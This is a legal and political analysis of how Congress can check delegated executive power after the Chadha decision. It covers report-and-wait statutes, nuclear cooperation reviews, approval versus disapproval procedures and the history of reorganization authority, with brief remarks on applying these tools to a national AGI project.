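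Under Blackmun's test, there might once have been a good argument for striking down the economic powers along with their veto, because the powers are very broad and Congress had provided a specific way to take them back. That argument is much harder to make after 1985, because Congress knew by then that it could not have the veto and chose to keep the delegation.

### The emergency tariffs

In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and the trade deficit, then used IEEPA to impose tariffs of at least 10 percent on imports from all trading partners, with much higher rates for some. The total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent at one point. The administration argued that courts could not review the emergency declarations, and House rules stopped members from forcing votes to end them.

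In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six Supreme Court justices held that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. Roberts wrote the opinion, but only Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the part that bears on Congress's ability to recover delegated power. In that part, Roberts applied the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear authorization from Congress for an extraordinary power. He urged caution partly because, on the administration's reading, only "a veto-proof majority in Congress" could restrain the President once he had declared an emergency.

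Gorsuch developed this point in his concurring opinion, writing that Congress might use appropriations to influence how the President exercises a power, and might sometimes get him to withhold a veto by bargaining over them. He did not expect this to be easy. If the Court ruled for Trump, a later President could put tariffs on gasoline-powered cars in the name of climate change, and Gorsuch asked what President "would willingly give up that kind of power".

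The other three justices in the majority, Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough to decide the case. Barrett doubted that judges may invent special rules to obstruct a delegation the Constitution allows, asking, in a passage Lawfare quotes, "who are we to get in the way?" Kavanaugh, dissenting with Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, thought the statute clearly covered tariffs. He also suggested that the President could impose most of them under other laws, though Roberts replied that those laws have their own limits and procedures.

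No majority opinion holds that courts should read delegations narrowly because Congress cannot easily take them back. Such a holding would help only with statutes whose meaning is unclear. IEEPA plainly lets the President block imports and prohibit transactions, and Congress still needs his signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to end an emergency that he wants to continue. A court would have just as little room to narrow a law that expressly directed the President to build and deploy an AGI.

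Some members of Congress have tried to fix the emergencies law. The House Transportation Committee's *ANS to H.R. 3988* (2024), substitute text for a pending bill, would let the President renew an emergency only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving the renewal.

### Writing the answer into the statute

Congress can also say in advance what should happen if a court strikes down its check on the executive. It has three kinds of clause available:

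| Clause | Typical wording | Effect if the veto is invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Severability | If a court holds any provision invalid, the rest of this Act remains in force | The executive keeps the power, without the veto |
| Inseverability | If a court holds section A invalid, section B has no effect | The power in section B ends |
| Fallback | If a court holds section A invalid, section C applies instead | A substitute procedure replaces the veto |

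Under *Alaska Airlines*, only "strong evidence" of a contrary intent overcomes a severability clause. The Supreme Court does not treat the absence of such a clause as a sign that Congress wanted the whole statute to fall. A Congress that cares more about its veto than about the power it delegates therefore takes a serious risk by including a standard severability clause, and some risk by not addressing severability at all.

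An inseverability clause ought to carry at least as much weight as a severability clause, because in it Congress directly states what it would have done without the invalid provision. Courts might not always follow one, however. Rehnquist stressed in *Chadha* that a severability clause does not conclusively settle what Congress intended, and a judge could say the same about an inseverability clause.

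The deficit law at issue in *Bowsher v. Synar* is a good precedent for fallback clauses. If a court invalidated the Comptroller General's role, a joint committee was to put the spending cuts into a joint resolution, which would take effect only if Congress passed it and the President signed it. The Supreme Court applied that clause, so it did not have to guess what Congress would have preferred.

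The 1986 law on Washington's airports contained something closer to an inseverability clause. Congress evidently expected a challenge to the law's board of review, and provided that if the board could not act "by reason of a judicial order", the airport authority could not take any action that the law required it to submit to the board. According to the Congressional Research Service, the airport directors would not be free to carry on unsupervised if they lost the board.

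After the Supreme Court ruled against the board in 1991, Congress replaced the board's veto with a power to make recommendations. If the directors rejected a recommendation, they had to report to Congress and wait 60 days. Board members no longer had to be members of Congress, but they had to come from lists drawn up by its leaders, and eight of the nine were still senators or representatives. The appeals court in Washington struck down this version too, because the board could still delay the directors' decisions at its own discretion. Congress abolished the board in 1996.

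## Report-and-wait laws and nuclear cooperation agreements

Congress often delays executive decisions through report-and-wait laws, although the appeals court objected to the second airport board's power to delay decisions. These laws require the executive to notify Congress of a planned action and wait a set period before taking it. Chief Justice Burger cited such laws with approval in *Chadha*, including the one that requires the Supreme Court to send Congress its new rules of procedure for the federal courts before they take effect.

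A fixed delay is constitutional because Congress finishes its lawmaking before the delay begins. Both houses pass the waiting period as part of a statute, and the President signs it. The wait then applies to every decision the statute covers, whether or not members object, and ends without a vote. The House's resolution against Chadha, by contrast, changed what the Attorney General had to do without giving the President a say. During an ordinary waiting period, Congress can change the executive's duties only by enacting another law.

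The wait gives Congress time to enact that law. According to the Congressional Research Service, members can also use it to ask for explanations and press for changes before the executive commits itself. For international agreements, the Congressional Research Service (2023) distinguishes two versions. Under a disapproval procedure, the agreement takes effect unless Congress enacts a joint resolution against it. An approval procedure puts Congress in a much stronger position, because the agreement takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it. Arms sales, which have their own waiting periods, follow a disapproval procedure.

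A report-and-wait law also has to specify what the executive may do during the waiting period. Usually the executive may not take the planned action, but Congress can allow part of it or some interim step. For example, when a President asks Congress to cancel spending, the 1974 budget law lets the President withhold the money in some circumstances while Congress considers the request. A law on a national AGI project would have to specify whether engineers could keep training a model while Congress reviewed a plan to deploy it.

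### Counting the days

A 30-day period can last much longer than a month, depending on which days count. Some statutes count calendar days, and others count days of session, on which a chamber meets. A few count legislative days, which last until the chamber formally adjourns and can run over several calendar days. The Congressional Research Service also describes "days of continuous session", which include weekends and other days when neither chamber meets, but exclude any day on which either chamber is in recess, meaning adjourned for more than three days.

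Suppose the executive sends a notice on Friday, July 31, and both chambers then leave until Tuesday, September 8. After they return, they meet Tuesday through Friday every week. The count begins the day after the notice.

| What the statute counts | Thirtieth day | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar days | August 30 | 30 days |
| Weekdays, leaving out Labor Day | September 14 | 45 days |
| Days of continuous session | October 7 | 68 days |
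| Days of session | October 28 | 89 days |

If the statute counts calendar days, the waiting period ends more than a week before members return. A President who wanted to avoid a vote could time the notice accordingly.

The figure for continuous session depends on how the chambers take their break. If they hold pro forma sessions, which are brief meetings every few days that usually involve no business, neither chamber adjourns for more than three days. The whole summer then counts, and the period ends on August 30. The Senate has used pro forma sessions to prevent recess appointments, but they can also shorten the time Congress has for review by more than a month.

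### Section 123, step by step

Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act is one of the more elaborate report-and-wait laws. It governs major civil nuclear cooperation with other countries, such as the export of reactors and fuel. The Arms Control Association (2026), which campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, lists nine criteria for these "123 agreements". For instance, the partner must keep whatever it receives under permanent safeguards and get American consent before enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel, either of which can yield material for a bomb. If a partner that is not a recognized nuclear-weapon state sets off a nuclear device, the United States can demand its exports back.

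The procedure for a major agreement runs as follows:

1. The President approves the agreement and determines in writing that it will promote the common defense and security without posing an unreasonable risk to them.
2. He sends the text to Congress with a Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statement, which explains how the agreement meets the nine criteria. The statement has a classified and an unclassified version.
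3. The administration consults the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee for 30 days of continuous session.
4. Congress as a whole has another 60 days of continuous session to act.

An agreement that meets all nine criteria takes effect at the end of the waiting period unless Congress enacts a joint resolution of disapproval. The President may exempt an agreement from a criterion if he finds that insisting on it would seriously harm American nonproliferation aims or otherwise jeopardize the common defense. An exempted agreement takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it.

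This arrangement is clever because Congress wrote its main objections into the criteria in advance, and a President who wants to set one aside must first win a vote. But an agreement that meets the criteria still gets the easier procedure, even if it raises a danger that Congress did not think of when it wrote them.

Less significant agreements go only to the two committees, which can waive the 30-day wait by written resolution, according to the U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*. This waiver looks doubtful under Burger's test, since two committees would be changing the executive's legal duties without passing a law. However, the executive has little reason to object to a waiver that lets it act sooner.

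Section 123 originally let the two houses block an agreement by concurrent resolution. In 1985, after *Chadha*, Congress replaced this with a joint resolution of disapproval, which the President can veto. Under the rule for counting days, reproduced in OpenJurist's *42 USC 2159*, only the final adjournment of a Congress, which happens every two years, breaks the continuity of a session. If the 90 days are not over by then, the count apparently has to restart in the next Congress.

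### China and India

Ronald Reagan submitted a nuclear cooperation agreement with China in July 1985. His administration presented it as meeting all nine criteria, so it would have taken effect if Congress had done nothing. Congress passed a joint resolution approving the agreement on conditions, and Reagan signed the resolution in December. The government could not license exports until the President certified, among other things, that China had provided more information about its nonproliferation policies.

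Bill Clinton was the first President to make that certification, in January 1998. Sanctions imposed after the 1989 massacre in Beijing caused part of the delay, but the conditions had held up exports for more than three years before the massacre. Reagan would probably have vetoed a resolution of disapproval, but he accepted a conditional approval that had much the same effect for the time being. The Arms Control Association suggests that Congress could attach similar conditions to cooperation with Saudi Arabia.

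India could not meet the criteria. It had nuclear weapons, had never joined the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and did not accept international safeguards on all its nuclear facilities. In 2006 Congress passed the Hyde Act, which allowed the President to exempt India but still required Congress to approve the final agreement. George W. Bush submitted it on September 10, 2008, when Congress was about to leave for the elections and he had four months left in office.

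The ordinary review could not have finished in time, so Congress passed a special law that approved the agreement with India without waiting for the review. The House voted 298 to 117 and the Senate 86 to 13, and Bush signed the law on October 8, four weeks after he had submitted the agreement. A statutory delay binds the executive, but a later Congress can waive it if the President agrees. Supporters had hoped the agreement would lead to reactor sales, but according to the Arms Control Association, no American company has sold India a reactor since.

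The 2008 law still let Congress disapprove, by joint resolution, the further arrangement India would need before it could reprocess American fuel. PolicyRisk's *Title 42, §2159* gives the deadline for committees to report such a resolution as 15 days, instead of the usual 45. If a committee misses its deadline, the resolution leaves the committee automatically.

### The Saudi agreement

In July 2026 the Trump administration signed a 30-year nuclear cooperation agreement with Saudi Arabia. It could let the Saudis enrich uranium, possibly with American technology, after a two-year joint study. It does not require them to adopt the Additional Protocol, a standard agreement that gives international inspectors wider access, including to undeclared sites. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman has said that Saudi Arabia will develop a nuclear weapon if Iran does.

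The nine criteria include neither a ban on enrichment nor the Additional Protocol, so the agreement does not need Congress's approval. When Marco Rubio was a senator, he and Senator Edward Markey wrote a bill that would have required both for Saudi Arabia, but it did not pass. Congress later required only that the President send a report justifying any new agreement without the Additional Protocol. The administration sent its report in November 2025. Rubio, by then Secretary of State, was one of the two officials whose memorandum on the agreement went to Congress in August 2026.

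The administration also gave Congress two side letters that remain classified. Senators of both parties asked for their release, pointing out that the government had made dozens of nuclear agreements without withholding such information. Classification would be a much larger problem if Congress had to review a secret AGI project.

Trump submitted the agreement on August 24. Ninety calendar days from then would have ended on November 22. Senators instead counted from September 14, when the agreement appeared in the Senate's record, according to Dunya News' *US senators expect vote after midterms on Trump's nuclear power pact* (2026). By their count, the period ended on December 13, exactly 90 calendar days later. They excluded no days for the election campaign, presumably because the chambers held pro forma sessions.

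House Democrats had announced a resolution of disapproval by September 17 (Zengerle, 2026, *US Democrats look to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal*). Senators Jeff Merkley and Markey introduced theirs on October 15. Merkley's office said the Senate could vote on it after November 29 (*Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026), which is 45 days after its introduction and consistent with the committee deadline. Without the three extra weeks, that date would have been a week too late.

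On December 1 the two senators said they expected a vote within days. They were unlikely to win majorities in both houses, which Republicans controlled until January, but they wanted members to go on record, according to The Express Tribune's *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026). Democrats had won both houses in the November elections, but the review period would end before the new Congress met. If the administration had waited until mid-October to submit the agreement, the old Congress would have ended before the 90 days were up, and the review would probably have started again under Democratic majorities.

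Trump could still have vetoed a resolution of disapproval from the new Congress. *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), an analysis from the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington, predicted that the agreement would enter into force in December. It argued that the incoming majorities could still use Congress's budget and oversight powers to make the agreement hard to carry out.

### Delays that Congress can start or extend

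Each of these statutes fixes the length of its waiting period in advance. The constitutional question is harder if Congress, or someone who answers to it, can decide in a particular case whether the executive has to wait or for how long.

The leading cases concern government contracts. Under the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984, a company that loses a bid can protest to the Comptroller General, the head of Congress's audit office. While he considers the protest, the agency generally must wait to award the contract, or halt work if it has already awarded it. He originally had 90 working days to decide, and he could shorten the pause by dismissing a frivolous protest or lengthen it if he saw good reason. The agency does not have to follow his recommendation, but he reports any refusal to Congress.

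This arrangement looked vulnerable after the Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* that the Comptroller General could not set budget cuts. The Reagan administration thought the arrangement unconstitutional and told agencies to ignore the pause. Two federal appeals courts disagreed with the administration, though for different reasons, as the Congressional Research Service shows.

In *Ameron v. U.S. Army Corps of Engineers* (1986), the Third Circuit asked whether Congress had given the executive a power and then interfered with its use. It found the interference trivial because the Comptroller General could take only the time he needed to resolve the protest, and the agency could go ahead in certain urgent cases and could reject his advice.

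In *Lear Siegler v. Lehman* (1988), the Ninth Circuit asked whether Congress's agent controlled the outcome or only affected it. The judges saw no use in labeling the pause legislative or executive. They weighed Congress's need for the procedure against the disruption to the executive, and upheld the law because the pause was short and the agency could override it.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in *Hechinger v. Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority* (1994), which concerned the second airport board. It distinguished the board's delays from those in the contract cases for two main reasons. The board decided for itself whether to start a delay, whereas a private company starts the pause in a contract dispute. A contracting agency can also go ahead in an emergency, but the airport's directors had no way to override the delay.

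The first reason seems better. A bidder protests because it wants the contract, so Congress cannot easily use the procedure to hold up a project it dislikes. The airport board could hold up projects it disliked, and the mere threat of delay might be enough to get its way. The second reason, taken alone, would also count against many ordinary report-and-wait laws, which have no emergency exception but which nobody doubts are valid.

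### The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act

The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015 requires the President to submit any agreement about Iran's nuclear program to Congress, which usually has 30 days to review it. During that time he may not lift statutory sanctions on Iran. If both houses pass a joint resolution of disapproval, the bar continues for up to 12 more days while he decides whether to sign it. If he vetoes the resolution, the bar continues for another 10 days so that Congress can try to override him.

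Without the extensions, Congress could pass a resolution of disapproval on the last day of the review and the President could lift the sanctions the next morning, before vetoing it. An override a week later might come too late to undo what he had done.

No one has had occasion to test the two extensions of the review period in court. When Barack Obama submitted the nuclear deal with Iran in July 2015, the review lasted 60 days, because Congress had set a longer period for agreements submitted around its summer recess. In September, 58 senators voted to end debate on a resolution of disapproval, two short of the 60 needed. The resolution never passed, so neither extension began.

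The argument against the extensions is that they fit Burger's definition of legislation. A vote of the two houses obliges officials to keep sanctions they could otherwise lift, and it does so before the President has signed anything. The extensions also have both features that troubled the court in *Hechinger*, since Congress starts them and the executive cannot override them.

On the other side, the extensions are short and fixed by statute, and they exist only to allow presentment while it can still make a difference. The Congressional Research Service notes that some lower courts have warned against taking Chief Justice Burger's definition of legislative action too literally. A congressional subpoena also changes what a private person has to do, but nobody thinks the President must sign it first.

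The second argument is probably stronger for the Iran act. The airport board could delay a plan on its own, but the act requires both houses to pass a bill and send it to the President. A law that let one house or a committee extend the wait would be much harder to defend, since it would give part of Congress a temporary veto, or an indefinite one if the extension could be renewed.

No court has drawn this line, however. The Supreme Court declined to hear the appeal in *Hechinger* and has never ruled on a delay that Congress can lengthen by its own vote. The appeals courts have balanced legislative and executive interests in different ways, so the result is hard to predict from their decisions. A delay of a week or two would also often end before a judge could hear the case.

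Congress can avoid the problem by setting a longer fixed period. The Iran act's periods of 30, 12 and 10 days add up to 52, and a fixed wait of 52 days would give Congress the same time without depending on a later vote. But the executive would then have to wait 52 days for every agreement, even those nobody objected to.

Even 30 days can be a long time in a crisis. In June 2026 Trump signed an interim agreement to end a war with Iran. *Congress must review Iran agreement, senators say* (Roll Call, 2026) reported that senators of both parties wanted to examine it, and *US lawmakers in the dark on Iran deal* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Trump was willing to send it to Congress. The White House provided the text the day after he signed, according to *Text of interim US-Iran agreement sent to Congress* (The News International, 2026), but supplying a copy is not necessarily the formal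 submission that starts the review. *Time to Repeal INARA and Move Forward with the Iran MoU* (Bridgeman, 2026) argued that Congress should repeal the 2015 act because the alternatives were to prolong the war or ignore the law.

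## Approval or disapproval: which default favors Congress

A review period helps Congress only if Congress can change the outcome before the period ends, and that depends largely on what happens if it does nothing. Inaction lets the executive's decision go ahead under a disapproval procedure but blocks it under an approval procedure. The choice of procedure therefore determines whether a President can prevail with the support of a third of one house or needs a majority in both.

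### Counting the votes

The table compares the two procedures with the old one-house veto, assuming that every seat is filled, every member votes and the Vice President breaks Senate ties in the President's favor.

| Procedure | Votes needed to stop the decision | Votes needed to save it | If Congress does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-house veto | 218 representatives or 51 senators | 218 representatives and 50 senators | It goes ahead |
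| Disapproval procedure | 290 representatives and 67 senators | 146 representatives or 34 senators | It goes ahead |
| Approval procedure | 218 representatives or 51 senators | 218 representatives and 50 senators | It does not go ahead |

The figures for disapproval assume that the President vetoes the resolution.

An approval procedure takes the same votes as the one-house veto that the Supreme Court struck down. The two differ only when Congress does nothing, because inaction then blocks the President's decision instead of letting it take effect. Approval is therefore harder on the President, who can no longer rely on a crowded calendar or an indifferent committee. Fisher calls it "a negative one-house veto" for this reason.

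Fast-track rules, which guarantee a measure a timely vote, help the President under an approval procedure and his opponents under a disapproval procedure. Without them, 41 senators can usually prevent a vote by refusing to end debate. This protects the President's decision if Congress must pass a measure to block it, but can kill his proposal if it needs Congress's approval, even when 59 senators support it.

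A President who vetoes a resolution of disapproval can expect the veto to stand. The political scientists McCarty and Poole counted 1,448 regular vetoes from 1789 through 1992, of which Congress overrode 104, or 7 percent. Ballotpedia's lower figure of 4 percent includes pocket vetoes, which occur when the President does not sign a bill and Congress has adjourned, leaving it no chance to override. The 7 percent figure is an imperfect measure of the veto's strength, since Congress may not pass a bill it expects the President to veto.

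### How presentment moves the outcome

The veto also affects what a President decides in the first place. William Eskridge and John Ferejohn explain why in *The Article I, Section 7 Game* (1992), named after the part of the Constitution that sets out how a bill becomes law. They treat lawmaking as a game in which the House, the Senate and the President each prefer some point on a line of possible policies. In ordinary lawmaking, Congress proposes a change and the President can veto it. After Congress delegates the decision, the executive makes the change and Congress has to pass a law to reverse it, so the President's veto protects the new policy instead of the old one.

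A simplified example with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. Suppose a President wants to cut an agency's staff by 60 percent, while the middle member of the House prefers a cut of 20 percent and the middle member of the Senate 25 percent. Given a choice between a proposed cut and no cut, each member picks whichever is closer to the cut they prefer, so each will accept a cut up to twice that size. The House therefore accepts cuts of up to 40 percent and the Senate up to 50 percent.

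An override depends on different members, the ones whose votes complete a two-thirds majority in each chamber, and their preferences are closer to the President's. Suppose the one in the House prefers a cut of 35 percent and so tolerates a cut of up to 70 percent, and the one in the Senate prefers 40 percent and so tolerates up to 80 percent.

| Arrangement | Resulting cut |
|---|---|
| Congress writes an ordinary bill | 20 to 25 percent |
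| One-house veto | 40 percent |
| Two-house veto | 50 percent |
| Disapproval procedure | 60 percent |
| Approval procedure without amendments | 40 percent |

Under the disapproval procedure, the President gets everything he wants. He could have gone as far as 80 percent before both houses would override him. He does not need to use his veto, because members who know they lack the votes to override it will not bother to pass the resolution. Disapprovals and vetoes can therefore be rare even when the President ignores Congress entirely.

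The approval procedure brings the cut back only to 40 percent. If Congress wrote the bill, the President would sign a cut of 20 or 25 percent into law because he would rather have that than nothing. When he writes the plan and Congress cannot amend it, he can ask for the largest cut that the less willing house will accept. So an approval procedure with fast-track rules is better for Congress than disapproval, but worse than ordinary legislation.

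The strength of the President's veto matters too. *Veto Power*, a chapter on games of this kind, notes that presidents of European republics can typically only delay a law briefly and ask parliament to reconsider. If the American President had only that power, majorities in both houses could insist on their disapproval, and the cut in this example would be 50 percent.

In a passage that Postell quotes, Eskridge and Ferejohn concluded that *Chadha* had helped implement a preference for "presidential rather than congressional policymaking". They said the same of *Chevron*, the 1984 case behind the courts' later practice of deferring to agencies.

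Their model leaves out party loyalty and the limits on Congress's time. Members do not always vote for the policy they like best. Some Republicans supported the water and Everglades bills, then voted to uphold Trump's vetoes. If party loyalty is strong enough, a President whose party controls both houses may get the full 60 percent under an approval procedure as well. When Congress does not find time to vote, disapproval becomes even weaker, and approval may block plans that most members would accept.

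### When disapproval still works

The Congressional Research Service lists four situations in which a resolution of disapproval can still succeed. One is a change of administration, because a new President has little reason to protect a predecessor's decision. Congress has overturned regulations in this situation. Another is a decision by a body that the President does not direct, such as an independent agency or the local government of Washington, D.C., because the President may agree with Congress that the decision was a mistake.

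A President may also sign a disapproval because he thinks a veto would hurt him too much politically. This is more likely if Congress puts the disapproval into a bill that he needs. Fisher notes that Congress was already overturning spending deferrals this way before *Chadha*, although it could have used a one-house veto. Reagan later signed the law that canceled his own housing deferrals. But some Presidents veto anyway, as Trump did with resolutions against arms sales in 2019. Congress then needs two-thirds of each house to override the veto.

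A change of administration or a mistake by an independent agency does not help Congress overturn a decision that the sitting President supports. Congress then needs either a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto or a President who is willing to concede. A national AGI project would probably be one of the President's highest priorities, so Congress could not count on him to concede.

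Requiring approval also has drawbacks. The Congressional Research Service warns that Congress may act too slowly in an emergency, or may never get around to approving something that most members support. Frequent proposals could also take up a great deal of its time, as suspensions of deportation did after 1948, so approval suits a few large decisions much better than thousands of small ones.

Some statutes add an approval option to a disapproval procedure, so that Congress can end the waiting period early by enacting an approval under fast-track rules. Hoover's 1932 reorganization law had a similar option, which allowed Congress to shorten the sixty-day wait by passing a concurrent resolution of approval. This option lets the executive act sooner when nobody objects, but it doesn't help opponents, because a President can still prevail by waiting out the period.

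### The REINS Act and the one-house veto

The main constitutional objection to approval procedures is that they seem to restore the one-house veto the Court struck down in 1983, since either house can stop a decision by withholding its vote.

Lawyers have debated which default favors Congress mostly in connection with the REINS Act (Regulations from the Executive in Need of Scrutiny). Levin explains in *The REINS Act* (2015) that the bill would prevent any "major rule", meaning a regulation with a large economic impact, from taking effect until Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. The House has passed versions several times, including in 2023, but the bill has never become law, so no court has ruled on it.

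Adler (2013), in *Placing 'REINS' on Regulations*, considers the constitutional objections to the REINS Act unfounded. The bill's defenders point out that a joint resolution of approval passes both houses and goes to the President, which is all *Chadha* requires. The Regulatory Review's *The REINS Act* (2011) also defends the bill but acknowledges that it would have functionally the same effect on agencies as the old legislative veto.

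Jonathan Siegel, a law professor, offered a more ambitious defense, which the Congressional Research Service summarizes. He argued that the bill would take away the agencies' power to issue major rules, so that they could only propose them. A house that did not pass the resolution would be declining to enact a proposal, as either house may do with any bill.

Levin calls this "proposal theory" a fiction, because agencies would draft major rules under the same procedures as other rules and courts could review them in the same way. The only real difference would be that a major rule needed Congress's approval before taking effect. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Why the REINS Act Is Unconstitutional* adds that an agency could later amend or repeal an approved major rule, which it could not do if approval had turned the rule into a law. Siegel himself accepted that approval would not make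 the rule a law.

Burger's reasoning in *Chadha* nevertheless favors the bill's defenders. He compared the effect of the House's vote with what would have happened without it. Under the REINS Act, if the House does nothing about a major rule, the rule never takes effect and nobody's legal position changes. An approval procedure also meets his objection to lawmaking by silence, since a rule takes effect only after both houses have voted for it and the President has signed the resolution (or Congress has overridden his veto). Either house can still block a rule by withholding approval, but this is a weak objection because either house can block any bill the same way.

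The critics' best argument comes from *Bowsher v. Synar*, in which the Court said that "once Congress makes its choice in enacting legislation, its participation ends". If a statute has already given an agency the power to issue a rule, a house that withholds approval interferes with the agency's use of that power. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the answer may depend on whether Congress is reviewing a legal rule or a proposal.

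Congress's safest option is to give the executive no power to act until the resolution passes. The President can always recommend a bill, and a statute that guarantees a vote on his recommendation takes no power from him. Section 123 works roughly this way for nuclear agreements that the President has exempted from one of its criteria.

Adding an approval requirement to an existing power is riskier than repealing the power and inviting proposals. The added requirement looks more like a one-house veto, and a court might sever it, leaving the President with the power and no check on it. If Congress has repealed the power, a President who defeats the approval clause in court still has no power to use. Siegel's theory is a weak description of the REINS Act but good advice for anyone drafting a different bill. A drafter could also answer the Center for Progressive Reform by having each resolution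 give the proposal legal force and specify who may amend it.

Congress cannot turn a power that the President gets from the Constitution into a right to make proposals, because Congress did not grant that power. The Regulatory Review draws a related distinction between agency rulemaking and enforcement. Agencies make rules only because Congress has delegated that authority, but enforcing the law is an executive function, and attempts by Congress to control it "might be suspect".

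Congress's leverage also depends on whether the President already has the power. If he does, Congress needs his signature, or two-thirds of each house, to repeal it and make him seek approval instead. If he is still asking for it, a majority in either house can refuse to grant it without an approval requirement. The House used this leverage against Roosevelt in 1938. A President who could build an AGI with authority and money he already had would have little reason to sign a law requiring Congress's approval, but one who needed a new statute might have to accept that requirement.

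### Reorganization plans from Hoover to Reagan

The President's authority to reorganize the executive branch provides a historical test, because Congress applied very different kinds of review to much the same power. The counts below are from the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Reorganization Authority* (2012).

| Laws in force | How Congress could review a plan | Plans submitted | Plans rejected |
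|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 | Either house could reject it | 11 | 11 |
| 1933 | Waiting period, with no special way to reject it | Not counted | None |
| 1939 and 1945 | Both houses could reject it by concurrent resolution | 12 | 3 |
| 1949 to 1981 | Either house could reject it | 103 | 19 |
| 1984 | Congress had to enact a joint resolution approving it | 0 | 0 |

After Hoover's failure, 93 of 115 plans took effect. (White's dissent in *Chadha* gives 23 rejections rather than 22.) Some of these plans made large changes, such as creating the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare in 1953, the Environmental Protection Agency in 1970 and the Federal Emergency Management Agency in 1978.

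Congress could also stop plans that mattered to a President. John F. Kennedy tried to create a department of urban affairs and housing in 1962, first by ordinary legislation and then by a reorganization plan, and failed both times. The House responded by voting to ban creating new departments by reorganization plan, and the ban became law in 1964.

Congress rejected plans no more often under the one-house veto than under the two-house veto. It rejected 18 percent of plans under the one-house laws from 1949 on and 25 percent of the twelve plans under the two-house laws, although twelve plans are too few to support much of a comparison. Presidents probably adjusted their plans to what Congress would accept, as Eskridge and Ferejohn's model predicts. Carter's plans provide some direct evidence of this. A 1977 law let the President amend a plan during the first 30 days after submitting it. Carter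 amended six of his ten plans, and Congress rejected none of the ten.

Congress had grown reluctant to renew the authority before the Supreme Court ruled. Each grant lasted only a few years, and when Nixon asked for another four years in 1973, during the Watergate scandal, Congress let the authority lapse. Senator Robert Byrd proposed renewing it for two years on condition that both houses approve each plan by concurrent resolution, to prevent "default approval by a busy or an apathetic Congress". His bill died in committee. Gerald Ford asked for a renewal in 1975, but apparently nobody introduced a bill.

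Congress revived the authority for Carter in 1977. Representative Jack Brooks, who chaired the House committee responsible, doubted that the legislative veto was constitutional and wanted both houses to approve each plan, but Congress kept the one-house veto. The authority lapsed again in April 1981. That year the Senate passed a renewal written in terms of approval. A plan would take effect if both houses approved it or if one approved it and the other did not vote, but it would also take effect if neither voted, so inaction would still have favored the President. The House did not act on the bill.

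### The lapse of 1984 and the attempts at revival

After *Chadha*, Congress ratified all the reorganization plans already in force, in case anyone challenged them, and required a joint resolution of approval for any new plan. Fast-track rules limited committee time, debate and amendments, though the President could modify his plan in the first 60 days.

Reagan had no real chance to use the new procedure. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Reorganization Authority* (2025), the Senate passed the bill on October 11, 1984 and adjourned the next day. Reagan signed it on November 8. The law let him submit plans until December 31, but only while Congress was in session, and the Senate did not meet again until January 3.

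Budget documents show that the Reagan administration proposed in early 1985 to extend the 1984 authority through 1988, and that it repeated the request in the next two budgets. Fisher's other explanation for what followed, that the approval requirement was so onerous that the administration decided not to ask for a renewal, conflicts with those requests. A Senate committee held a hearing on a bill in the 1985–86 Congress, but the bill went no further.

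Later presidents also asked for the authority on these terms. George W. Bush wanted it to be permanent. In 2004 the House passed a version limited to intelligence agencies, but negotiators removed it from the final bill. Barack Obama asked in 2012 for two years of authority, with a plan to merge six trade and business agencies into one. His bill got a hearing in the Senate, but neither house voted on it.

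In 2018, with the Trump administration's support, a Senate committee approved a bill to renew the President's reorganization authority. The committee added a condition that a plan would need three-fifths of the Senate unless at least five members of each party sponsored the resolution approving it. Members evidently worried that under fast-track rules a President's own party could approve whatever he sent. The full Senate never took up the bill.

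The same worry arose in February 2025, when Senator Mike Lee and Representative James Comer introduced the Reorganizing Government Act. They promised an up-or-down vote on Trump's plans, according to the Office of Senator Mike Lee's *Sen. Lee, Rep. Comer Introduce a Bill to Fast-Track Pres. Trump’s Government* (2025). The bill kept the approval requirement but let a plan abolish whole departments, independent regulatory agencies and programs that Congress had created by statute. It prohibited plans that increased the number of federal employees or total spending.

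House Oversight Democrats called the bill the "Dismantling Government Act" and objected that it would give Republicans in Congress "filibuster-proof" power to approve what Trump and Elon Musk were doing. That fairly describes how fast-track approval works when one party controls the presidency and both houses. The sponsors could reply that elected majorities would still have to vote for each plan. But senators who opposed a plan could not filibuster it, as they could an ordinary bill, or soften it by amendment.

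A House committee approved the measure in March 2025, but the reported text of the U.S. Congress' *Reorganizing Government Act of 2025* (2025) shows that it did not become available for action on the House floor until January 27, 2026. The bill would have renewed the authority only through the end of 2026, so Trump would have had less than a year to use it.

### Whether approval killed the authority

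Presidents submitted more than a hundred plans under legislative vetoes and none after Congress began requiring approval. The drop does not show that the approval requirement was the cause, because no President has ever had a working version of the new procedure. There is therefore no record of Congress receiving a plan under that procedure and failing to approve it.

The lapses of 1973 and 1981 also count against this explanation, because Congress withheld the authority in both years even though it could still have attached a one-house veto. Congress remained reluctant after 1984, although several presidents wanted the authority even with the approval requirement, presumably because they still valued a guaranteed vote without amendments.

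Congress had reasons unrelated to the choice of default. Reorganizations can change which committees oversee which agencies, and Obama blamed committees protecting their turf. Unions representing federal employees told a House committee in 2003 that a fast-track procedure would leave too little opportunity to resolve objections. Congress had also shown that it could itself reorganize the government, by creating the Department of Homeland Security and overhauling the intelligence agencies after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Presidents also asked for more authority than before, as the proposals of 2012, 2018 and 2025 would all have lifted the ban on abolishing departments.

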